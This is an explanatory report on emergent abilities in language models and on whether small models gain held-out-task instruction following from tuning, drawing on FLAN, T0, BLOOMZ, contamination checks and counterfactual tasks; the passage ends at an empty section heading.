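# Emergent abilities in small language models after instruction tuning, and what they mean for predicting capabilities

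## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

In research on language models, an emergent ability is one that small models lack and larger models have. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) established this definition and collected several dozen examples, from three-digit addition to exam questions in history and law. One example is the ability to carry out new kinds of task after training on written instructions for many others. The evidence available in 2022 suggested that this training helped models with tens of billions of parameters and made smaller ones worse. Other experiments then found the same ability in much smaller models. The disagreement matters beyond this one ability because developers want to use cheap small models to predict what expensive large ones will do, and they cannot do so if the small models show no sign of the ability.

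### Size, compute and loss

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Almost any task can be written as text for the model to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives translation into Swahili as an example. The user writes a sentence that introduces the Swahili for a phrase but stops before giving it, and a good continuation is the translation.

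The network's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, the network predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the correct token more probable. Billions of these corrections produce a base model, which has learned only to predict text. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a family of eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. In this report, a small model has about 10 billion parameters or fewer.

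Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate it at six operations per parameter for each token of training text, or C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. Compute and size usually rise together within a family of models, but a smaller model can use more compute than a larger one if its developer trains it on enough additional text.

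The pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss would be zero if the model always gave the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it always gave it one half, and 2.30 if it always gave it one tenth.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough training text, the loss follows a simple formula:

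$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whatever the starting size. Going from 10 million parameters to 1 billion lowers the loss from about 3.4 to 2.4, which raises the probability the model gives a typical true token from about 3 percent to 9 percent. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law, and similar ones hold for the amount of text and for compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, adds a floor below which the loss cannot go, giving the general form L = L∞ + aC^(−α). The part of the loss above the floor forms a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The slope differs between experimental regimes, and the book treats the law as a local empirical model, not a theorem. Researchers are still studying why the loss follows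 a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines the popular suggestion that the pattern comes from power laws already present in the data.

The loss that falls smoothly is an average over all kinds of text. A model can lower it by getting better at predicting commas and common phrases, so the formula can't be used to tell whether the model can add two numbers.

### Prompts and instruction tuning

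To find out whether a base model can do a task, researchers put the task into a prompt, the text that the model is to continue. In zero-shot testing the prompt holds a description of the task and no worked examples. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, reprints an example from the GPT-3 work:

```
Translate English to French:
cheese =>
```

Few-shot testing puts a few solved cases before the one that the model has to complete:

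```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
cheese =>
```

Brown and colleagues typically included between 10 and 100 solved examples in the prompt. The model's parameters stay fixed, so anything it picks up from the examples is lost once the prompt is gone. The examples can show how the task works and what form the answer should take, so a low zero-shot score may reflect a misunderstood request.

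Instruction tuning does change the parameters. It is a further round of training in which each example consists of a request in ordinary language and the right response. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, introduced the method under the name FLAN. They took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and trained a base model on the mixture. One of their instructions reads:

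```
Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'
```

Instruction tuning might train a model to answer a translation request with "Le chien court." If the model then translates well, that reveals little about whether it can follow instructions in general, because it practiced translation. A better test is a held-out task, which researchers deliberately excluded from the tuning, given zero-shot, meaning without examples in the prompt. If the tuned model does better on held-out tasks than the base model did, it has learned something about following instructions in general.

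### The definition and the curve it implies

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models" but is present in larger ones. They trace the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" argued that large systems can behave in ways that their parts do not suggest. On a graph of task score against model size or training compute, an emergent ability appears as a line that stays near the chance level, the score that guessing would obtain, until some critical point and then climbs well above it. The flat part is near 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options, and near zero on an arithmetic problem that the model must answer exactly.

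GPT-3's arithmetic is the standard example of an emergent ability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* tested the model on 2,000 random problems of each type and counted only exactly right answers. The table compares two of these tests with TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The scores are few-shot accuracies from the paper's appendix, and the compute figures come from Wei and colleagues.

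| Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | TriviaQA (%) | 2-digit addition (%) | 3-digit addition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 16.3 | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 26.5 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 32.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 42.3 | 8.9 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 51.6 | 11.9 | 0.90 |
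| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 57.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 71.2 | 100 | 80.4 |

Factual knowledge improves with each increase in model size. Accuracy on three-digit addition stays below 1 percent for the first six models, which span a more than fiftyfold range of sizes, and then rises sharply. Memorized sums do not explain the rise, because a search of the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions found only 17 of them.

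The point at which the ability appears is less clear than the table may suggest. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, where the model gets about one addition in twelve right. Someone who wanted to use the model as a calculator would put it at 175 billion. Because the family has no model between these two sizes, the figures don't show how steeply accuracy rises or where in that thirteenfold gap most of the increase happens.

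### Where the thresholds lie

Wei and colleagues compiled a list of thresholds from earlier experiments. The selection below spans the list's range. Google built LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind built Gopher.

| Ability or method | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad for 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognizing toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
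| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Following instructions after tuning | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The model sizes differ by a factor of more than 13,000, so "emergent" does not mean "found only in very large models". The scratchpad method, which trains a model to write out the intermediate steps of a calculation before the result, begins to help at 40 million parameters, a third of the size of the smallest GPT-3 model. Jason Wei's longer list of such abilities, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, gives the model in which each one first appeared. In 14 of the 137 entries, that model had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

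Two of the rows, the scratchpad and instruction following, concern methods, for which emergence is defined differently. Wei and colleagues count a method as emergent if it brings no improvement, or does harm, until the model is large enough. The baseline is the same model without the method, rather than chance. A small model can therefore score above chance on a held-out task and still not show emergent instruction following, if it scored just as well before tuning. In the FLAN experiment, tuning lowered the held-out scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised those of models with 68 billion or more. The experiment tested no sizes in between, so the threshold for that recipe could be anywhere above 8 billion, up to 68 billion.

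Not all tasks behave this way. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers from many fields, and Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of its tasks by how performance changed with model size. They judged 67 emergent, while 58 improved smoothly with size, 45 stayed at chance for every model, and 40 fitted none of these descriptions. Two of the researchers sorted the tasks by eye, and they concede that "near-random" leaves room for judgment. No type of task was clearly prone to emergence. Arithmetic and mathematics, the source of the best-known examples, had a fairly low share of emergent tasks.

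### Three claims in one word

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) find no consensus on what "emergent" means, though they call the 2022 definition the most used. They write that this definition added unpredictability and the size of the jump to older ideas of emergence. Textbooks have since made both part of the word's meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as ones that "appear suddenly" past a threshold, but notes that critics attribute the apparent suddenness to how researchers score the tests.

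The word "emergent" now implies three claims about an ability: absence, suddenness and unpredictability. Absence means that models below some size do not have the ability. Suddenness means that once the ability begins to appear, performance goes from nothing to good over a narrow range of sizes. Unpredictability means that no one could have foreseen the ability from smaller models' results. The three claims often occur together, as they seem to in the curve for three-digit addition, but they are logically separate.

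An ability can be absent in small models and present in larger ones without appearing suddenly or unpredictably. Suppose, as an invented example, that models of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion parameters score 25, 25, 28, 31, 34 and 37 percent on a four-option test. The two smallest models score at chance, so the ability is absent in them and present in the larger ones, as the definition requires. But above 2 billion parameters the score rises gradually, and anyone who had seen the results up to 8 billion could have forecast the last two by adding three points for each doubling in size.

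An ability can also appear suddenly and still be perfectly predictable. Suppose one appears in full once a model's pretraining loss falls below 2.4. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, models reach that loss at about 0.9 billion parameters, so a developer who knew the threshold could name the size in advance. The developer could not learn the threshold from small models that all score at chance, and would have to find it some other way. Whether anyone can do that for a real ability is an empirical question.

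An ability can be unpredictable even when some small models have it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that, on many tasks, models of the same size either solve the task reliably or fail at it entirely, depending on the seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. Larger models succeed more often. On such tasks, nobody can tell before training whether the next small model will have the ability.

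The 2022 evidence supports the three claims to different degrees. The claim that the abilities are absent in smaller models had the most support, but only as measured by the usual scores. Wei and colleagues computed the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA models of up to 27 billion parameters scored close to chance. On all six, the loss improved with size even among the models scoring near chance, so something relevant to the task was improving before the score rose. They still called the abilities "emergent" because they could not use the improving loss to predict the size at which the score would start to rise.

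The test of word meanings listed above is a good example of unpredictability. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one worked example, even at 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues suspected the model's design or its training objective, and proposed trying a different architecture of similar size. PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's own developers had misjudged what it would take to improve the result. But one wrong guess does not show that better forecasting is impossible, and in 2022 hardly anyone had tried to develop a method for it.

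### Thresholds that move

Wei and colleagues warned against treating the listed thresholds as minimum sizes. They wrote that the size at which an ability first appears "is not an immutable property of the ability", and that better data, designs or training procedures might lower it.

Parameter count alone does not determine whether a model has an ability. The main evidence given for this was a comparison of three models on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, including logic grid puzzles, spotting anachronisms and naming a film from a string of emoji. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion performed near chance on these tasks, while PaLM with 62 billion beat chance on all 14.

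The case is weaker if one measures scale by compute. Google trained the 62-billion-parameter PaLM on 780 billion tokens, against 300 billion for GPT-3, but the training runs took similar numbers of operations, 2.9 × 10²³ for PaLM and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Between these two models, the threshold moved in parameters but barely in compute. LaMDA is a better contrast because it used 5.5 × 10²³ operations, almost twice as many as PaLM, and still failed. Wei and colleagues could only suggest possible causes. PaLM's training text held more computer code and more languages other than English than LaMDA's, and PaLM splits numbers into single digits. Nobody had varied these factors one at a time, since each trial would have required another enormous training run.

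Their classification of tasks, read together with Wei's longer list, shows a more striking case that they did not discuss at length. On three further BIG-Bench tasks, the first model to beat chance was the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had stayed near chance. This PaLM used about an eighth of GPT-3's compute. Two of the three tasks involve debugging code and reading Persian, which fits the suspicion that the training data made the difference. These results also mean that in 2022 a small model, defined as one under 10 billion parameters, already had abilities that a model more than twenty times its size lacked.

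The model size needed for instruction following had also begun to fall. Wei and colleagues noted that Sanh and colleagues had obtained similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, a sixth of the size at which FLAN succeeded. The rest of this report depends on which of the three claims fails if someone gets a small model to solve tasks that its tuning never included.

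The claim of absence is the easiest to refute. One small model that clearly gains on held-out tasks is enough to disprove that models of its size cannot have the ability, provided the tasks were new to it. That result might not refute suddenness, because better training may shift the whole curve toward smaller sizes and leave the jump as steep as before. To test suddenness, researchers need many models of closely spaced sizes and a score that registers partial progress. The result might not refute unpredictability either. Only a correct forecast made before the larger model exists is evidence against unpredictability.

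## Choosing tasks the model has not been trained on

Researchers use "unseen" in several senses, so whether a held-out task counts as new to a model depends on which one they mean. In natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The premise "A dog is running through the park" entails "An animal is outdoors", contradicts "The dog is asleep", and neither entails nor contradicts "The dog is chasing a ball". The table lists what "unseen" could mean for an NLI test, from weakest to strongest.

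| What is new | Example | What a good score may still rest on |
|---|---|---|
| The examples | Tuning used part of an NLI dataset and the test uses the rest | Quirks of that dataset, such as typical wording |
| The dataset | Tuning used one NLI dataset and the test uses another | Practice at NLI |
| The task type | Tuning used no NLI dataset | Practice at a similar task, such as spotting paraphrases |
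| The task and all its close relatives | Neither tuning nor pretraining contained NLI or anything much like it | General skill at following instructions |

To support a claim that a model can follow instructions in general, researchers need to test it on at least a new type of task. In the strictest sense, "not trained on" means the model has never seen the task in any training data, which is nearly impossible to verify for a model pretrained on trillions of words of web text.

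### How FLAN and T0 held tasks out

To test FLAN on a dataset, Wei and colleagues excluded every dataset of the same task type from tuning, not just the test dataset itself. They sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type, including natural language inference (NLI), translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. To test NLI, they removed every NLI dataset, tuned a base model of 137 billion parameters on the other clusters, and gave it NLI questions zero-shot. They then repeated the process from the untuned base model with a different cluster removed, so FLAN is a series of models, each tuned without a different type of task. This design requires a lot of compute, because each tuning run took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores.

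"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" compared models of different sizes and found that tuning made the small ones worse. For this comparison, it reduced the compute needed by holding out three task clusters at once (NLI, commonsense reasoning, and answering factual questions from memory) and tuning each size of model on seven others.

Removing one cluster from training is not enough if another covers nearly the same skill. Two sentences are paraphrases if each entails the other, so training a model to spot paraphrases also trains it on something close to NLI. Wei and colleagues therefore also dropped the paraphrase datasets when they tested NLI, and vice versa. They acknowledged that assigning tasks to clusters is partly subjective.

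T0 is the 11-billion-parameter model that succeeded where FLAN's small models had failed. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) also collected 62 datasets and sorted them into 12 types, but they tuned a single main model with four types held out at once: NLI, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. They chose NLI partly because most people can do it without being taught, so it seemed a fair test of generalization.

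The two teams disagreed about which tasks are close relatives of NLI:

| Data used in tuning when the test was NLI | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase datasets | No | Yes |
| Sentence-completion datasets | Yes | No |

Sanh, Webson and colleagues gave two reasons for keeping paraphrase data. The first was that entailment runs in one direction and paraphrase in both, and when one of them read through two of the NLI datasets, almost none of the entailment examples were also paraphrases. The second was an experiment in which training on a paraphrase dataset before an NLI dataset gave worse results than training on the NLI dataset alone. But they thought sentence completion, which asks for the most plausible ending to a sentence or short passage, might be too similar to NLI. Researchers had introduced one such dataset as "commonsense inference", a supplement to NLI. The FLAN model tested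 on NLI had trained on several sentence-completion datasets, which were part of FLAN's commonsense cluster.

Each team therefore trained on a task related to NLI that the other had excluded as too similar. The cited paraphrase experiment is better evidence than an argument from definitions because it measured whether one task helped with the other, but it covered only one pair of datasets. A direct test would be to tune two models that differ only in whether their training includes the disputed data, then compare their NLI scores.

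T0's categories also leaked because "question answering" is so broad that some of its datasets contain questions about entailment or pronouns. Every question in one dataset, ReCoRD, amounts to identifying what a phrase refers to. The team held ReCoRD out but found it impractical to inspect every other dataset for similar questions.

The T0 researchers also tested the model on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, such as solving logic grid puzzles and telling true statements from common misconceptions. Because contributors had written these tasks to probe novel skills, the researchers inferred that the tasks were unlikely to overlap much with the tuning data. This approach avoids the argument over categories, but it relies on the contributors' intentions rather than a measurement of overlap.

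The choice of prompt can also leak information about a held-out task into the experiment. The T0 team reported the median score over all its prompts for each dataset and chose which saved version of the model to test using only the training tasks. Wei and colleagues also reported an average over prompts, but their main comparison with GPT-3 used the prompt that scored best on labelled examples from the held-out task.

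A model can score much lower on a held-out task type than on a dataset it was tuned on. On HellaSwag, a four-option sentence-completion test, T0 scored 34 percent, while a version whose tuning data included HellaSwag scored 86 percent. The prompts caused part of the gap, since T0 scored 58 percent when the team removed the instructions from them.

### Similarity between individual examples

FLAN and T0 both classified whole tasks as seen or unseen. *The Right Time Matters* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2024) examined individual examples instead, and concluded that generalization after instruction tuning is "not truly 'zero-shot'" because it depends on how closely the tuning examples resemble the test examples.

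One research team tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and tested copies saved during tuning on tasks absent from the tuning data. On one collection of tasks, scores for agreement with the reference answers rose from about 15 to over 35 in the first 10 training steps, which used only 160 examples. Because these scores fluctuated a lot, the team switched to measuring the model's loss on the correct answers.

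The next experiment used 1,600 training tasks and 255 unseen ones, and changed only the order of the training examples. When the model trained on one group of tasks after another, its loss on some unseen tasks dropped abruptly, at step 150 for one task and at steps 400 and 450 for two others. The pattern was different when the data was shuffled. These results suggested that particular examples were responsible for much of the gain.

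To find out which ones, the team used a small separate model to convert each example into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The cosine similarity of two vectors is high when they point in nearly the same direction. The first version of the paper, *Zero-Shot Generalization during Instruction Tuning*, combines two cosine distances into one measure for each training example *i*:

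$$\mathrm{WSD}_i = w_{\text{avg}}\,\mathrm{AD}_i + w_{\text{min}}\,\mathrm{MD}_i$$

AD is the average distance from the training example to all the test examples, and MD is the distance to the nearest one. The first weight is 1, and the second brings the two terms to the same order of magnitude. A low value means the training example resembles the test set.

Training on the nearest examples first reduced the loss on unseen tasks fastest and by the most. Training on the farthest first gave worse results than a random order. Sorting single examples also worked better than sorting whole tasks, which suggests that task labels only roughly indicate which examples help.

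Another comparison separated the effect of order from the effect of content. Two runs began with examples unlike the test set. One continued with dissimilar examples, while the other switched to similar ones halfway through. Their losses were alike until the switch, at about step 950, and then the loss fell further in the run with similar examples.

He and colleagues tested one model in a few runs, and they acknowledge that their similarity measure lacks a strong theoretical basis. They also measured loss, which can fall without the model getting more answers right. The vectors mix topic, wording and format, so it is unclear which kind of similarity matters.

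Even so, this result means that "unseen" is a matter of degree. A test can belong to a held-out task type and still closely resemble some of the tuning data, such as a reading-comprehension dataset that includes questions about whether a passage supports a statement. A small model that improves on such a test has generalized, since it never saw those questions, but perhaps only to questions much like the ones it was tuned on.

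### What the pretraining data may contain

Pretraining data may still include a task that was held out of instruction tuning. Web text may contain the test questions with their answers, which researchers call contamination, or it may contain ordinary examples of the task. Sanh, Webson and colleagues point to websites that list trivia questions and answers, which in effect train a base model to answer factual questions from memory.

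Both teams searched their pretraining text for test examples. Wei and colleagues marked an example as possibly leaked if it shared a run of roughly 13 words with that text, then scored the model again on the clean examples. On RTE, an NLI dataset, 183 of 277 examples were clean, and the model scored 84.2 percent on them and 84.1 percent overall. On the first part of ANLI, also an NLI dataset, only 14 of 1,000 examples were clean. The model did better on those 14 than on the whole set, but a single answer shifts accuracy on them by 7 points, so the comparison is nearly useless.

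It matters which part of an example has leaked. In that part of ANLI, 97 percent of the overlaps were in the premises, many of which come from Wikipedia. A model that has read a premise still has to work out how it relates to a new hypothesis. The T0 team therefore counted the two separately. They searched for exact matches of 16 tokens and inspected the hits by hand:

| Test text | Matches in T0's pretraining data |
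|---|---|
| ANLI premises | 337 of 1,000 |
| ANLI hypotheses | 6 of 1,000 |
| RTE hypotheses | 156 of 3,000 |
| HellaSwag examples | 912 of 10,000 |

The matching RTE hypotheses were mostly short facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". HellaSwag is more worrying because the web page that supplied the start of a passage also contains its correct ending.

These searches are informative, but they only catch copied text. *LastingBench* (2025) notes that string matching has difficulty detecting paraphrased test content. A search for copies also can't show whether the model learned the same task from other examples in the pretraining text.

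### Checking models whose training data is secret

Many developers do not release their models' training data, so outsiders must infer contamination from a model's behavior. Membership inference methods use the probabilities a model assigns to a text to judge whether the model was trained on it. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which this signal was weak for modern models and small changes in wording altered the result.

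*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested the detectors and found that they solved 201 of 335 test cases, or 60 percent. One method still worked on small benchmarks, but it needed a comparison set of similar examples that the model had certainly not seen, which is hard to obtain. No method could reliably identify which part of a benchmark the model had trained on. This is a serious gap because it is legitimate to train on a benchmark's official training portion but not on its test portion.

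Detection works better in some narrow areas. *BenchChecker* (2026), which detects leaked examples in bug-fixing tests, needs only a model's text output. It reaches an AUC of about 0.9, so it ranks a random leaked example above a random clean one about nine times in ten, and it wrongly flags fewer than a tenth of clean examples. But its method includes running code against a test suite, and most language tasks have no equivalent.

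*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten detection methods and found that signs of contamination could disappear after further training on clean examples.

A positive result from a good detector is therefore more informative than a negative one. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that detection can show that a problem exists but can never rule one out. Even a positive result has limits, since finding a test question in the training text does not prove that it affected the model's answer (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

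Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by using tests written after the training data was collected. This helps against copied answers, though a new test may still pose a familiar kind of task. A more thorough solution is to control the pretraining data, which is practical when the model is small. *Nothing from Something* (2026) pretrained a model the size of GPT-2 on filtered web text, then trained it on arithmetic with one digit missing and tested it on that digit. The model generalized most easily to digits in the middle of the range and had more difficulty toward zero and toward the highest digit (9 in base 10, 7 in base 8). Because the researchers chose which digit to withhold, they could compare degrees of newness directly instead of guessing what a web-trained model had read.

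### Altered tasks

Another approach is to change the rules of a familiar task so that remembered answers become wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 such "counterfactual" tasks, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and addition in unusual number bases.

In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, 27 and 35 stand for different numbers. The last digits, 7 and 5, add up to twelve, which is one nine plus three, so we write 3 and carry 1 to get 63. The procedure for adding is the same in both bases, but a model that has memorized 62 will get the base 9 answer wrong.

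A model might also fail because it misunderstood the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler comprehension check. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, such as 20 after 18.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all large models at the time, on altered versions of familiar tasks. On most of these the models beat chance but did clearly worse than on the originals, and accuracy in arithmetic sometimes fell from near perfect to near zero. All of them added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it. The models seemed to combine a general method with procedures specific to the usual version. Newer models are far stronger, so the size of these gaps is now mainly of historical interest.

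Success on an altered task is good evidence against simple recall, but failure can have several causes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the altered version may be harder. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) supports this possibility, since its models needed several times as many distinct training numbers to learn arithmetic in some bases as in others. A difference in performance between bases therefore does not prove memorization.

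A similar dispute arose over letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. Critics saw models' poor results as evidence that the models could solve only analogies resembling their training data. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes the failures to trouble counting positions in the shuffled alphabet.

Altering a task does not guarantee that it is new to the model. Wu and colleagues did not claim that base-9 arithmetic was absent from their models' pretraining data. *MatheMagic* (2025) makes exact recall less likely by generating problems at test time with one of nine rule changes, such as swapping addition and multiplication, but a model's training data may have included those rules too.

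Altered tasks are also harder to use with small models, because researchers learn little from the results unless the model can understand the changed rule. Wu and colleagues tried openly available models in 2023 but left them out because the models followed instructions so poorly that the team often could not extract an answer.

### What a report must state

Before readers accept that a small model solved an unseen task, they need at least the following information:

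- The datasets used for instruction tuning, the rule for grouping them into tasks, and the groups that the researchers held out.
- Any related tasks that stayed in the tuning data, with the reasons for keeping them and, if possible, the test score without them.
- The similarity between the test examples and their nearest neighbors in the tuning data, and how the researchers measured it.
- How the researchers chose the prompts and the saved version of the model, and whether they used any answers from the held-out task to do so.
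- What the pretraining data was and how they searched it, with separate counts of matching questions and answers and the number of clean examples that remained.
- The time between the test's publication and the end of the training data, and, for any contamination detector, how often it wrongly flags clean examples. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends recording both.

Researchers who cannot search the pretraining data can say only that they held the task out of instruction tuning, because the model may have seen it during pretraining.

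## Comparing small and large models before and after instruction tuning

To find out whether instruction tuning works only on large models, researchers need to take base models of several sizes, tune a copy of each on the same data, and give both versions the same held-out tasks. For a model with N parameters, the gain is

$$G(N) = S_{\text{tuned}}(N) - S_{\text{base}}(N)$$

where S is the score. Instruction tuning counts as emergent if G is zero or negative in small models and positive in larger ones.

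The base model's score is hard to measure because an awkward prompt makes it too low, which makes the measured gain from instruction tuning too high. Two teams could report different gains for the same pair of models if one team gave the base model better prompts.

### FLAN loses at 8 billion parameters and below

For FLAN, Wei and colleagues compared models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning each one on about 40 tasks. Average performance on the held-out tasks clearly improved in the two largest models and fell in the other three.

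Wei and colleagues suggested that the small models had run out of capacity. With few parameters, a small model might learn the 40 tuning tasks and have no room left for the general skill of following instructions, while a larger model would have room for both. They offered this as one potential explanation and did not test it. If it is correct, other small models should also get worse when researchers tune them on dozens of tasks.

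The comparison of sizes averaged results over three types of task, which may also hide differences between them. A small model could have gained on one type and lost more on another. Even the 137-billion-parameter FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks. Many of the seven were phrased as unfinished text, and an instruction adds little when the task is already to continue a passage.

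### T0 gains at 3 billion and 11 billion

T0 showed the opposite result at a similar size. With 11 billion parameters, it matched or beat GPT-3, which is 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. It also did better than its own base model on all the held-out datasets when Sanh, Webson and colleagues gave both the same prompts, which is the more relevant comparison here. They repeated the tuning on a 3-billion-parameter base model, which improved too.

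The GPT-3 comparison shows how much a base model's score can depend on the wording of the prompt. GPT-3's developers had reported 63.5 percent on RTE, a two-option NLI dataset, using one prompt. When the T0 team tested GPT-3 on the same dataset with ten prompts, it scored 58.8 percent with the published prompt and a median of 53 percent with the other nine, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

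Sanh, Webson and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why their small models improved and FLAN's did not: T0 had a different architecture and pretraining objective, and its prompts were more varied in length and style. They left these explanations for others to test. T0 and FLAN also used very different training settings. The number of tuning tokens given for T0 below comes from *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which reused T0's tuning data.

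| | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder |
| Pretraining objective | Next token | Missing words, then next token |
| Tuning tokens | About 0.25 billion | About 13 billion |
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.001 |
| Prompts per dataset | 10 | 8 on average |
| Effect on small models | Loss at 0.4, 2 and 8 billion parameters | Gain at 3 and 11 billion parameters |

### Architecture and pretraining objective

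A decoder processes text from left to right, so its representation of each token can draw only on earlier tokens. GPT-3 and FLAN are decoders. In an encoder, every token can draw on the whole input. T0 is an encoder-decoder, which uses an encoder to process the question and a decoder to write the answer. A non-causal decoder is an intermediate design that processes the question in both directions and the answer from left to right.

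The pretraining objective is a separate choice. A model can learn to predict the next token, or it can learn to fill in hidden words, as in "The dog ___ through the park". The second objective is called masked language modeling.

Wang and colleagues trained models with each architecture and objective on the same 168 billion tokens of web text. They then tuned every model on T0's data for 13 billion tokens and tested it on T0's 11 held-out datasets, where random guessing scores 41.7 percent.

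| Architecture | Parameters | Pretraining objective | Before tuning (%) | After tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 4.8 billion | Next token | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Decoder | 4.8 billion | Gap-filling | Not tested | 50.3 |
| Non-causal decoder | 4.8 billion | Next token | 41.8 | 54.0 |
| Non-causal decoder | 4.8 billion | Gap-filling | Not tested | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | 11 billion | Next token | 41.7 | 45.8 |
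| Encoder-decoder | 11 billion | Gap-filling | Not tested | 60.6 |

Like FLAN, the model in the top row is a decoder trained on next-token prediction, and it has fewer parameters than the 8-billion-parameter FLAN that got worse after instruction tuning. It gained 9 points, so instruction tuning does not always harm small models of this type.

Architecture and objective help explain why T0 did so well. Gap-filling added almost 15 points in the encoder-decoder, about 1 point in the non-causal decoder, and nothing in the ordinary decoder. The architectures are harder to compare because the encoder-decoder has more than twice as many parameters as the others. Wang and colleagues matched the models by training compute instead, which is similar across the models because only part of an encoder-decoder processes each token.

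They also compared two objectives from the same starting model, training the next-token decoder on another 51 billion tokens before tuning. The tuned model scored 52.1 percent when the extra training was more next-token prediction, and 54.9 percent when it was gap-filling with the model converted to a non-causal decoder. Converting the model at the tuning stage, without any gap-filling, made no difference.

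A study of still smaller decoders gives stronger evidence against a fixed minimum size. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022) started from BLOOM, a family of multilingual decoders with 560 million to 176 billion parameters. They created BLOOMZ by tuning these models for 13 billion tokens on an extended version of T0's data, covering 46 languages. The held-out tasks were NLI, sentence completion and working out what a pronoun refers to. Tuning raised the average score even at 560 million parameters, and larger models gained more.

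This result is hard to reconcile with the capacity explanation as a general rule. The smallest BLOOM model has a fourteenth as many parameters as the FLAN model that got worse, and it was trained on a broader mixture of tasks. Capacity may still limit how much a model gains, which would fit the larger improvements at larger sizes. Measuring scale by compute does not restore the threshold either. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, pretraining the smallest BLOOM model took about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a hundredth of the compute listed for the smallest FLAN model that improved.

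### What the base model's prompts contribute

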